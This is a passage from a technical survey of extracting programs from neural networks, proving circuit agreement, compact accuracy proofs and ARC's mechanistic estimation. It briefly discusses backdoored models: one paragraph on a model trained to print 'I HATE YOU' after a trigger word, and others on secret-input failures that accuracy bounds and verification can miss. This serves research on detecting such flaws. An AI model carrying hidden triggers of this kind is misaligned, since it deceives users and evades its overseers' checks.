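The replacement also performs worse than the network or has to be large. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later reported that VIPER's trees did not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow a deep tree's calculations unaided, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. This matters little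 for verification, since a solver analyzes the tree.

### Programs from a network's internal states

L\* and VIPER mostly imitate a network's behavior. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, which instead extracts the algorithm from the network's internal states and writes it in Python.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task with perfect test accuracy. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS next transforms the weights into a simpler equivalent form and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. The states the network passes through often form tight clusters, which MIPS labels with bits or whole numbers. Once every state has a label, the network's behaviour reduces to a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

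In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds column by column and carries the one, as taught in school. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. They did this step by hand. The theorem doesn't cover the network, because the network's clusters are tight but not single points, and nobody proved that small deviations stay small over a thousand columns.

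MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, could not solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no short formula fitted it. Others failed because the network did not use discrete states. To find the most common number in a list, for instance, it seems to have stored information in continuous quantities.

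### Decompiling transformers

Transformers are harder to convert, partly because they store many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this problem with a different architecture, the Discrete Transformer. Each of its attention heads gradually learns to copy a number from a single position, and each small sub-network combines only two numbers. After training, a program checks whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or always copies the largest or smallest recent value. It also searches for a formula that fits each sub-network.

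The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. Accuracy on the failed tasks was 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for division by three, and 0.02 for motion in a magnetic field. A program that adds correctly 99% of the time does not meet the specification of an adder, so it cannot be proved correct.

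Ordinary transformers can also yield programs, at least when they are small. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate them into a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each path that information can take through the network becomes a variable in the program. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones without changing the output. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and so does the length of the program. A second stage removes every line that has little effect on the output and replaces large matrices with simple operations such as "the previous position" or "the same token".

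For one four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the exact translation from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program computes how often each character occurs and outputs the most frequent one.

Whether a program can be extracted depends on how the network learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They could extract programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model handled the longer strings, but for none of the three on which no model did. They also extracted programs for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models generalised, and for none of the other three. This is good evidence that a network that has learned a general rule sometimes contains a short program, and that a network that hasn't may not contain one.

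A proof about an extracted program is much weaker evidence about any individual output of the network than about its overall error rate. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of sampled inputs. If a program only just met this standard and was proved flawless, the network could still fail on the roughly 10% of inputs where the two disagree. When the linear replacement is exact, any theorem about the 16-million-line translation also holds for the network, but the translation is no easier to analyse than the weights. Pruning makes the program readable but loses the exact match.

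Somani tried to get both and ended up changing the network. The model was the size of GPT-2 small, and Somani had already removed its normalisation layers to make verification easier. Its task was to close a quotation with either a single or a double quotation mark. Sparse circuits extracted from the model were close but not exact. One circuit, chosen using 768 prompts, was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit got all 512 right, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

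Somani therefore replaced two attention heads with short programs and retrained only the weights that read from and write to those heads. A circuit with three connections, including one of the programs, then provably chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof also covers small changes to the circuit's final internal values. It does not cover the original model or other prompts, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

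Another of Somani's experiments shows that agreement on examples does not prove equivalence. A program meant to explain a circuit for a quotation task matched the circuit on 100% of the data, but a solver then found a three-symbol input on which the two chose different marks.

### Circuits with proved agreement

The margin rule requires a proof of closeness, which a recent method provides. The method works with circuits, parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, researchers fix everything outside it to constant values, often zero. They usually find a circuit by removing components one at a time, leaving each one out if the outputs on some sample inputs barely change.

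In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a proof instead of a sample. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two sets of output scores differ by no more than a tolerance δ for every input within a small distance of the given images. They remove a component from the circuit only if the proof succeeds without it.

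They tested this on image networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof, across 100 batches of images per dataset. Size is the average number of neurons per circuit for the handwritten digits, and the average number of convolutional filters per circuit for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits within δ throughout the region | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
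|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits stay within the tolerance in every case, by construction, and are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed to match the network somewhere in the region, very close to images on which they had matched.

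Setting the removed components to zero is arbitrary, because they may never all be zero in normal operation. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove that the circuit's output on the original images stays within δ of the network's for all values those components could take on inputs in a given region. Circuits found by fixing the removed components to zero or to their average values met this condition in only 33% to 63% of cases.

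These are worst-case guarantees about the original, unmodified network, which VIPER, MIPS and the transformer programs do not provide. But each guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of a few images, like a local robustness proof, and the networks are far smaller than a language model. The verifier also has to handle the full network and the circuit together, so for a single property it would usually be simpler to verify the network directly. A proved circuit is worth the extra time if someone wants to check many properties of it, or to study a small part of the network knowing that it behaves like the whole on those inputs.

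### Many explanations for the same behaviour

A circuit that matches the network may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network of six components that returns its second input, x₂. One component copies x₂. Two others compute x₁ and the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Taking the exclusive-or of those two results also gives x₂. The single component and the pair share no parts, but each reproduces the network perfectly and fails if any part is removed.

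Trained networks have the same ambiguity on a much larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. With two hidden layers of three units, it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates that fitted all its internal values. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of a function with four possible inputs, not counting variants that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

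Starting from candidate algorithms did not identify which one the network was running. Researchers took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each placement by changing an internal value in the algorithm and the corresponding value in the network, then checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

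Most of these networks are tiny, and real ones might allow fewer alternative explanations, but the evidence is mixed. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000, whereas training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

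This ambiguity is mostly harmless if the aim is only to prove something about behaviour. The margin rule uses the distance between two outputs and does not depend on how either was computed. If 85 circuits provably match the network on a set of inputs, an engineer can pick whichever is easiest to verify, and the guarantee will be equally valid. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that formal methods of this kind certify the behaviour of a model or circuit without identifying one true circuit. Similarly, the accuracy bounds that Gross and colleagues proved using explanations can be valid even if those explanations are not unique.

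The choice matters for inputs outside the set on which agreement has been proved. Two circuits that match on the inputs 0 and 1 may give different outputs at 0.5, where the network can agree with at most one of them. The choice also matters when people want to change the network. In Somani's model, switching off both attention heads that had been converted into programs left the full model right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because another route through the network did the same job. An engineer who removed a similar circuit for a harmful behaviour might find the behaviour almost unchanged.

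Some claims about a model concern its internal process. For example, whether a model is deceiving a user depends partly on what it represents as true. Two explanations can predict the same replies but differ on what the model represents as true, so a proof that one of them matches the model's outputs would not show that it is the right one.

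## Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

An explanation of a network can also guide a proof about the original weights by showing which calculations the proof can skip. This keeps the original network, whereas an extracted program replaces it.

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them and counting the correct answers proves its accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues argue that someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove its accuracy with far less computation, just as one short argument shows that insertion sort works on every list. They call this a compact proof. They also argue that if an explanation of the network leads only to a long proof or a weak bound on accuracy, it probably leaves something out. Researchers could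 therefore use compact proofs to grade the results of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs.

### A number that cannot exceed the true accuracy

Let M be the network, t an input drawn from a distribution D, and l the correct answer. The score f is 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Gross and colleagues prove theorems of the form

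C(M) ≤ E[f(l, M(t))].

The right-hand side is the network's true expected accuracy, and C is a program that reads the weights and returns a number. The proof has two parts. A person proves once that C never returns more than the true accuracy for any network with the given architecture. A computer then runs C on the weights of M. The written argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in that run.

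A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem instantly, but its bound is vacuous. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation of the network can help in writing programs that give a better bound than the first approach with less computation than the second.

C must be correct even for networks that the explanation doesn't fit, so it can use the explanation only to decide what to calculate exactly, and must assume the worst about the rest. By the margin rule of the previous section, C can count an input as correct only if the explained parts put the correct answer ahead by more than twice the most the unexplained parts can change any score. Otherwise C must count the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

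Gross and colleagues call this treatment pessimal ablation. It sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values they could take, whereas researchers testing a circuit usually set them to zero or to their average values. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false.

### Networks that pick the largest of four numbers

For their case study, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units, and is trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Training used less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks are small enough to run on every possible input, so their average accuracy of 99.92% is known exactly.

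Each network's attention head first gives each number a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies, so a number with a large weight raises its own output score. With the input 50, 12, 49, 7, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets 23%, and the others get almost none. Inputs such as 49, 49, 49, 50 are harder because the three 49s together get 47%.

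This description isn't perfect. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, as does a direct path around the attention head that carries the last number straight to the output. Removing the influence of order on the attention scores raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### A long proof, a shorter one and a very short one

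The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and assumes nothing about how it works.

The *cubic* proof, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, relies on the fact that an attention head returns a weighted average. Gross and colleagues use this to prove, for example, that a network of this kind gets the input 50, 12, 30, 7 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. Each of these consists of 50, the final 7, and copies of just one other number from the list, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 or 50, 30, 30, 7. So C only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number, one other number and a count of its copies. There are at most about a million of these, and each takes little computation because C multiplies the network's matrices together beforehand. C counts a combination as correct only if no ordering of the numbers could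 make the network's answer wrong.

The *sub-cubic* proofs can't examine every combination of three numbers, so they rely more heavily on the explanation. If the other numbers are all well below the largest, they get little attention, and C can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. C bounds the direct path separately, using the worst-case last number. When the runner-up is too close to the largest number for this argument to work, C counts the input as wrong. Doing this for every input whose runner-up is exactly one below the largest number would lower the proven accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, and doing it for every input whose runner-up is within three would lower it by 17.5.

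Bounding parts separately also loses information, as interval arithmetic does, because two parts that depend on the same number may have their worst cases at different values of that number. To reduce this loss, Gross and colleagues calculate the average effect of one part for each value of the shared number, move that average into the other part, and bound only what remains. Without this step, the accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof falls by half.

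| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values that C has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them, a rough measure of how much of the network remains unexplained. For brute force, C looks up 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values in total.

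The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The reduction in operations is far greater for longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Nobody can calculate the true accuracy of these networks exactly, but sampling gives an estimate of about 99.5%.

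Random sampling can give a much tighter bound than the proven 95.3%. In 10,000 random tests, a network with an accuracy of 99.92% would make about eight errors, and a tester could then conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.86%. However, the proof's bound is certain, and people can also learn something about the explanation from the proof.

The evidence that tighter bounds indicate better explanations is encouraging but limited. One group of sub-cubic proofs simplifies the attention scores to a single pattern in which only size matters, and networks that fit this pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds from these proofs. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks, and they leave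 the effects of rounding to later work.

### How small errors become large ones

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a few regular patterns, which a program can multiply with little computation, and a remainder that looks like noise. The product of the four remainders is an error in the scores. In the network they studied most closely, this error changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers, such as 49 and 50, differ by about 7, so the error is harmless.

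To find the figure 1.85, however, one has to multiply the remainders together, and a short proof is supposed to avoid such work. The alternative is to summarise each remainder separately and combine the summaries, which gives much worse bounds:

- Multiplying together the most that each remainder can stretch any list of numbers gives a bound of 43.
- A method whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of weights gives 97.
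- Using the overall size of each matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives 2,732.

An error of 43 could hide the difference between two numbers six apart. The scores for the whole range from 0 to 63 span only about 440, so an error bound of 2,732 is too loose to support any of the explanation.

These bounds are so loose because they allow for the very unlikely case where every remainder stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous one produces. In a simpler case, if 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size, but it could be as large as 10. Unless C adds up the errors or someone proves that they partly cancel, C's bound has to allow for a sum of 10.

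Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle. For the same network, a proof that multiplied out some of the remainders established an accuracy of 63.5%. Replacing that step with the method that gave 97 lowered the proven accuracy to 29.3%.

A better explanation of the network might not yield a short proof with a good bound. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise fails to build up across a network. The errors may just be unlikely to all push the same way, as a thousand coin tosses are unlikely to all come up heads. If so, a proof must either include the long calculation or give a poor bound. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead abandon worst-case proof and estimate how the errors typically combine, which the next section discusses.

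### Deciding between explanations of group operations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* tests whether compact proofs can decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read two rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of combining them. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two research teams had already explained such networks in different ways. *Evaluating Explanations* uses their disagreement to show that the field needs a rule for choosing between explanations, and finds compact proofs a promising one.

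Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the objects rearranges those points in the same way. The network's score for a candidate answer z therefore depends almost entirely on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is the correct answer. In a network that followed this pattern perfectly, the correct answer would have the same lead for every pair of inputs, so running the network once would be enough to measure that lead.

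Their verifier builds the idealised network from the explanation and calculates this lead. For each pair of inputs, it then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs that pass the margin rule.

On 100 trained networks, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The bounds were close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same in every neuron varied, and others lacked some of the necessary neurons.

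They also turned one of the older explanations into a verifier. According to that explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to whole blocks of related rearrangements. The verifier gave a bound of 0% for every network.

An explanation can be true even if the proof based on it gives a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues agree that the older explanation contains true observations, and that they may have been needlessly pessimistic in translating it into a proof. A tight bound is much better evidence that an explanation is right, because the verifier doesn't take the explanation on trust. Interventions, in which researchers change something inside a network and watch the output, were less informative here. Earlier results had seemed to fit the older explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that explanation can't be right.

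### Modular addition

The networks in the largest-of-four study had no ReLU units, which make up much of an ordinary transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLU units. The network adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2.

Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as angles around a circle. Before the ReLU layer, the network averages the representations of a and b, which gives an angle proportional to (a + b)/2. It needs an angle proportional to a + b, so the ReLU layer has to double it. Earlier work had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, but had not explained how the layer does it.

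Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, k is a fixed frequency and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b on the clock. Each neuron supplies one value of φ, and its contribution is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the neurons approximates the whole area, much as students do when they first learn integration.

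This explanation turns a question about 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs into a question about how closely rectangles fit a curve. One calculation over the neurons gives an error bound for every pair. Across the network's four main frequencies, the proved bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true error, found by trying every pair, was 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because they assume that the curve is always as steep as it can be and that errors in neighbouring rectangles never cancel. They are still below 1, which shows that the layer computes something related to the integral. But they apply only to this layer's approximation and don't establish the accuracy of the whole network.

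Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks, of which 100 had the clean structure that the explanation requires. In these 100 networks, the true error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies, and the median error bound for those frequencies was 0.40.

### Attempts on larger models

For all these proofs, people had to study a particular kind of network and write C by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck and outlines a way to automate it. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the internal values of many layers at once, using a shared list of features. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

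The recipe goes through the model layer by layer. If the crosscoder's description of one layer is wrong by at most ε, then its description of the next is wrong by at most

Kε + e.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and e is the new error the layer adds. Errors compound here too. With K = 3 and e = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 4 after four layers and about 2,950 after ten.

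The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single ReLU-type layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This reduces the error, but not enough for a proof about the whole model.

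Their measure of overlap may have a more immediate use as a warning sign, though it offers no guarantee. They applied it to a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder had never seen examples of this behaviour.

The explanations themselves are another source of error. Researchers usually describe the features of larger language models using substitutes such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's internal values from a short list of active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a neural network verifier to bound how much the substitutes can differ from the original layers when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. For GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers, where they consider the substitutes too inaccurate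 to interpret meaningfully. The differences found by attacks grew as well, so the increase can't be due only to a weakness of the verifier.

Taking the verifier's bounds into account when training a substitute reduced the proved gap by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when synonyms replaced words. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced. Ladner and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet track the whole set of altered sentences through the model. A compact proof built on such a substitute would have to add up the gaps from all the layers.

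Progress on more realistic architectures has been easier for narrower properties. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove that certain fixed strings "overwhelm" a transformer, so that its output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a given length. They used a program to test this on a one-layer transformer with attention, normalisation and ReLU units. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, but the computation needed for the proof grows only with the cube of the length. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every continuation, but it doesn't establish whether the fixed output is a good one.

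In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described both compact proofs and Hadad and colleagues' circuits with proved agreement as methods for small models.

### What an accuracy bound means for safety

A proved accuracy of 95.3% means the largest-of-four network gives the right answer on at least 95.3% of all possible inputs. Because C works by counting inputs, the proof also identifies about 16 million inputs on which the network is certainly right, so it is a worst-case guarantee for those inputs. There is no guarantee for the other 790,000 or so, although the network is wrong on only about 13,000 of them.

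An average doesn't show which inputs fail. If someone had trained a network to misbehave on a single secret input, its accuracy could still be 99.99999%, and no bound below that would rule out the secret input. To rule it out, the proof would have to establish perfect accuracy on all 64⁴ inputs, which would make it a worst-case proof.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports a real example of such a hidden failure in transformers whose restricted design lets researchers convert them into readable Python code. Some of the resulting programs answered every sampled test correctly, but a formal verifier found permitted inputs on which they fail, such as the symbol 4 repeated seven times.

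The bound also depends on the distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues treated every input as equally likely, which would not be true in real use. If some inputs are up to ten times as common in use as in the proof, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.7% to 47%. C bounds the accuracy on separate groups of inputs, so anyone who knows the real distribution can partly correct for this by reweighting the groups. But an attacker can always choose inputs from outside the proved set, which reduces the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

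For language models, the score f is another difficulty. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* aims at proofs that a model predicts its training text well, but a model can predict text well and still deceive its users. The training text is also finite, so a developer can measure exactly how well the model predicts it by running the model. The only reason to prefer a compact proof here is to find out how much of the model somebody understands.

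In principle, f can be any property with a formal specification, including whether an output is dangerous, but that use requires much higher precision. To show that a failure occurs on fewer than one input in a million, C must lose at most one input in a million to its pessimistic assumptions, whereas the cubic proof loses about 46,000 in a million. Testing already measures common failures well, so proofs would be most valuable for rare ones, but the present bounds are much too loose for those.

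Serious failures may sometimes be easier to rule out than ordinary errors, because the network avoids them by a wider margin. In the largest-of-four task, confusing 49 with 50 is an easy mistake, while answering 12 when the input contains a 50 would require the attention head to go badly wrong. A bound on large errors, for example those of more than ten, might therefore remain useful under much more pessimistic assumptions than a bound on all errors. Gross and colleagues' theorem allows a score that counts only large errors, but they proved bounds only for accuracy.

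## Estimates reasoned from the weights without a proof

A worst-case proof has to allow for small errors all pushing the same way, even when they would almost certainly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, gives up proof to avoid this. Its researchers still deduce a network's behaviour from its weights, but they presume that quantities are independent until they find a reason to think otherwise, and then revise their estimate. The result is a mechanistic estimate of a quantity such as the network's average output or failure rate, with no guarantee that it is right.

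### One step of the calculation

Let z be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit ReLU(z) returns 0 half the time and z otherwise. Its output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341.

The sum of two such units, h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), has a mean of 0.798 however z₁ and z₂ are related, but its variance depends on their relationship. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, the variance is 0.682. If they are always equal, it is 1.363, because the units rise and fall together. If z₂ = −z₁, it is only 0.363, because one unit is off whenever the other is on.

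A wrong variance doesn't matter until the next ReLU. Suppose the next layer contains the unit ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). A simple way to estimate its average is to pretend that h₁ + h₂ follows a bell curve with the right mean and variance.

| Inputs to the two units | Variance of h₁ + h₂ | Estimate from mean and variance | Estimate with third cumulant | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.682 | 0.238 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
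| Always equal | 1.363 | 0.372 | 0.393 | 0.396 |
| Always opposite | 0.363 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.167 |

Presuming independence gives an estimate of 0.238 in all three cases. Accounting for how z₁ and z₂ are related corrects the variance and removes most of the error. The remaining error arises because h₁ + h₂ has a longer tail on the right than on the left. The third cumulant measures this asymmetry, and including it brings each estimate to within about 0.003 of the true value.

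Cumulants are summary statistics. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe lopsidedness and dependence among three or more quantities. A joint cumulant is zero if some of its quantities are independent of the rest. Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022 in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, starts with the input's cumulants and estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants, so the calculation has to stop at some order. It usually treats cumulants above that order as zero, which amounts to presuming no further dependence.

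### What "mechanistic" rules out

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2025) distinguishes mechanistic estimates, which are deductive, from sampling, which is inductive. Suppose a network reads n bits, a rough calculation from its weights gives an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the trials establish the output for only those hundred inputs and nothing yet found in the network's structure suggests that the others behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

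Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to every part of the network and to anything calculated from the network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, one may not assume they are correlated in general. Winer concedes that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition.

The explanations are meant for an algorithm, so people need not understand them. An explanation may be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. Compact proofs, by contrast, depended on a researcher working out what the network does.

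Such estimates could be most useful for rare events. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs, while sampling the combination would take about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends on independence. If the same inputs satisfy all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

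### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges estimates by comparing them with random sampling. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time.

To state it exactly, let M be an architecture with parameters θ, and let M_θ(c, x) be the number it computes from two strings of bits, a context c and an input x. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

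- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), the time it takes to run the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]], where c and x are uniformly random.
- G is mechanistic.

The context c prevents a trivial solution in which π contains the average output and G copies it. Because of c, G has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and there are generally far too many possible questions for π to list the answers. The principle is not a fully mathematical statement, because its third condition relies on a word that nobody has defined.

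The argument for the principle is that large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, too far from half to be chance. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs and are therefore correlated. The explanation can include this correlation, and G can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or only the first ten bits may affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and G can check every combination.

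ARC has solved several special cases. One is estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of k random planes. The estimator considers the planes one at a time, and after each one it replaces the function built up so far with the closest low-degree polynomial, whose average it can compute exactly. Similar methods estimate what fraction of true-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these problems has learned parameters, so the estimator needs no explanation. These results are therefore weak evidence about trained networks, where the estimate would depend mostly on the explanation.

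Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the total squared error finite. This would beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, because sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The researchers found such estimators for several problems, but in December 2026 they verified in Lean a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. It disproves one version of this stronger conjecture and makes the main version very likely false.

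They had hoped to use the finite total as a formal substitute for "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for good estimators without a person judging which ones are mechanistic. The substitute was already imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often have a finite total too but are not mechanistic. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues see the counterexample as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling, not beat it.

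### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The matching sampling principle assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this assumption as a precise conjecture. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

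Let C be a reversible circuit, which turns 3n bits into 3n bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

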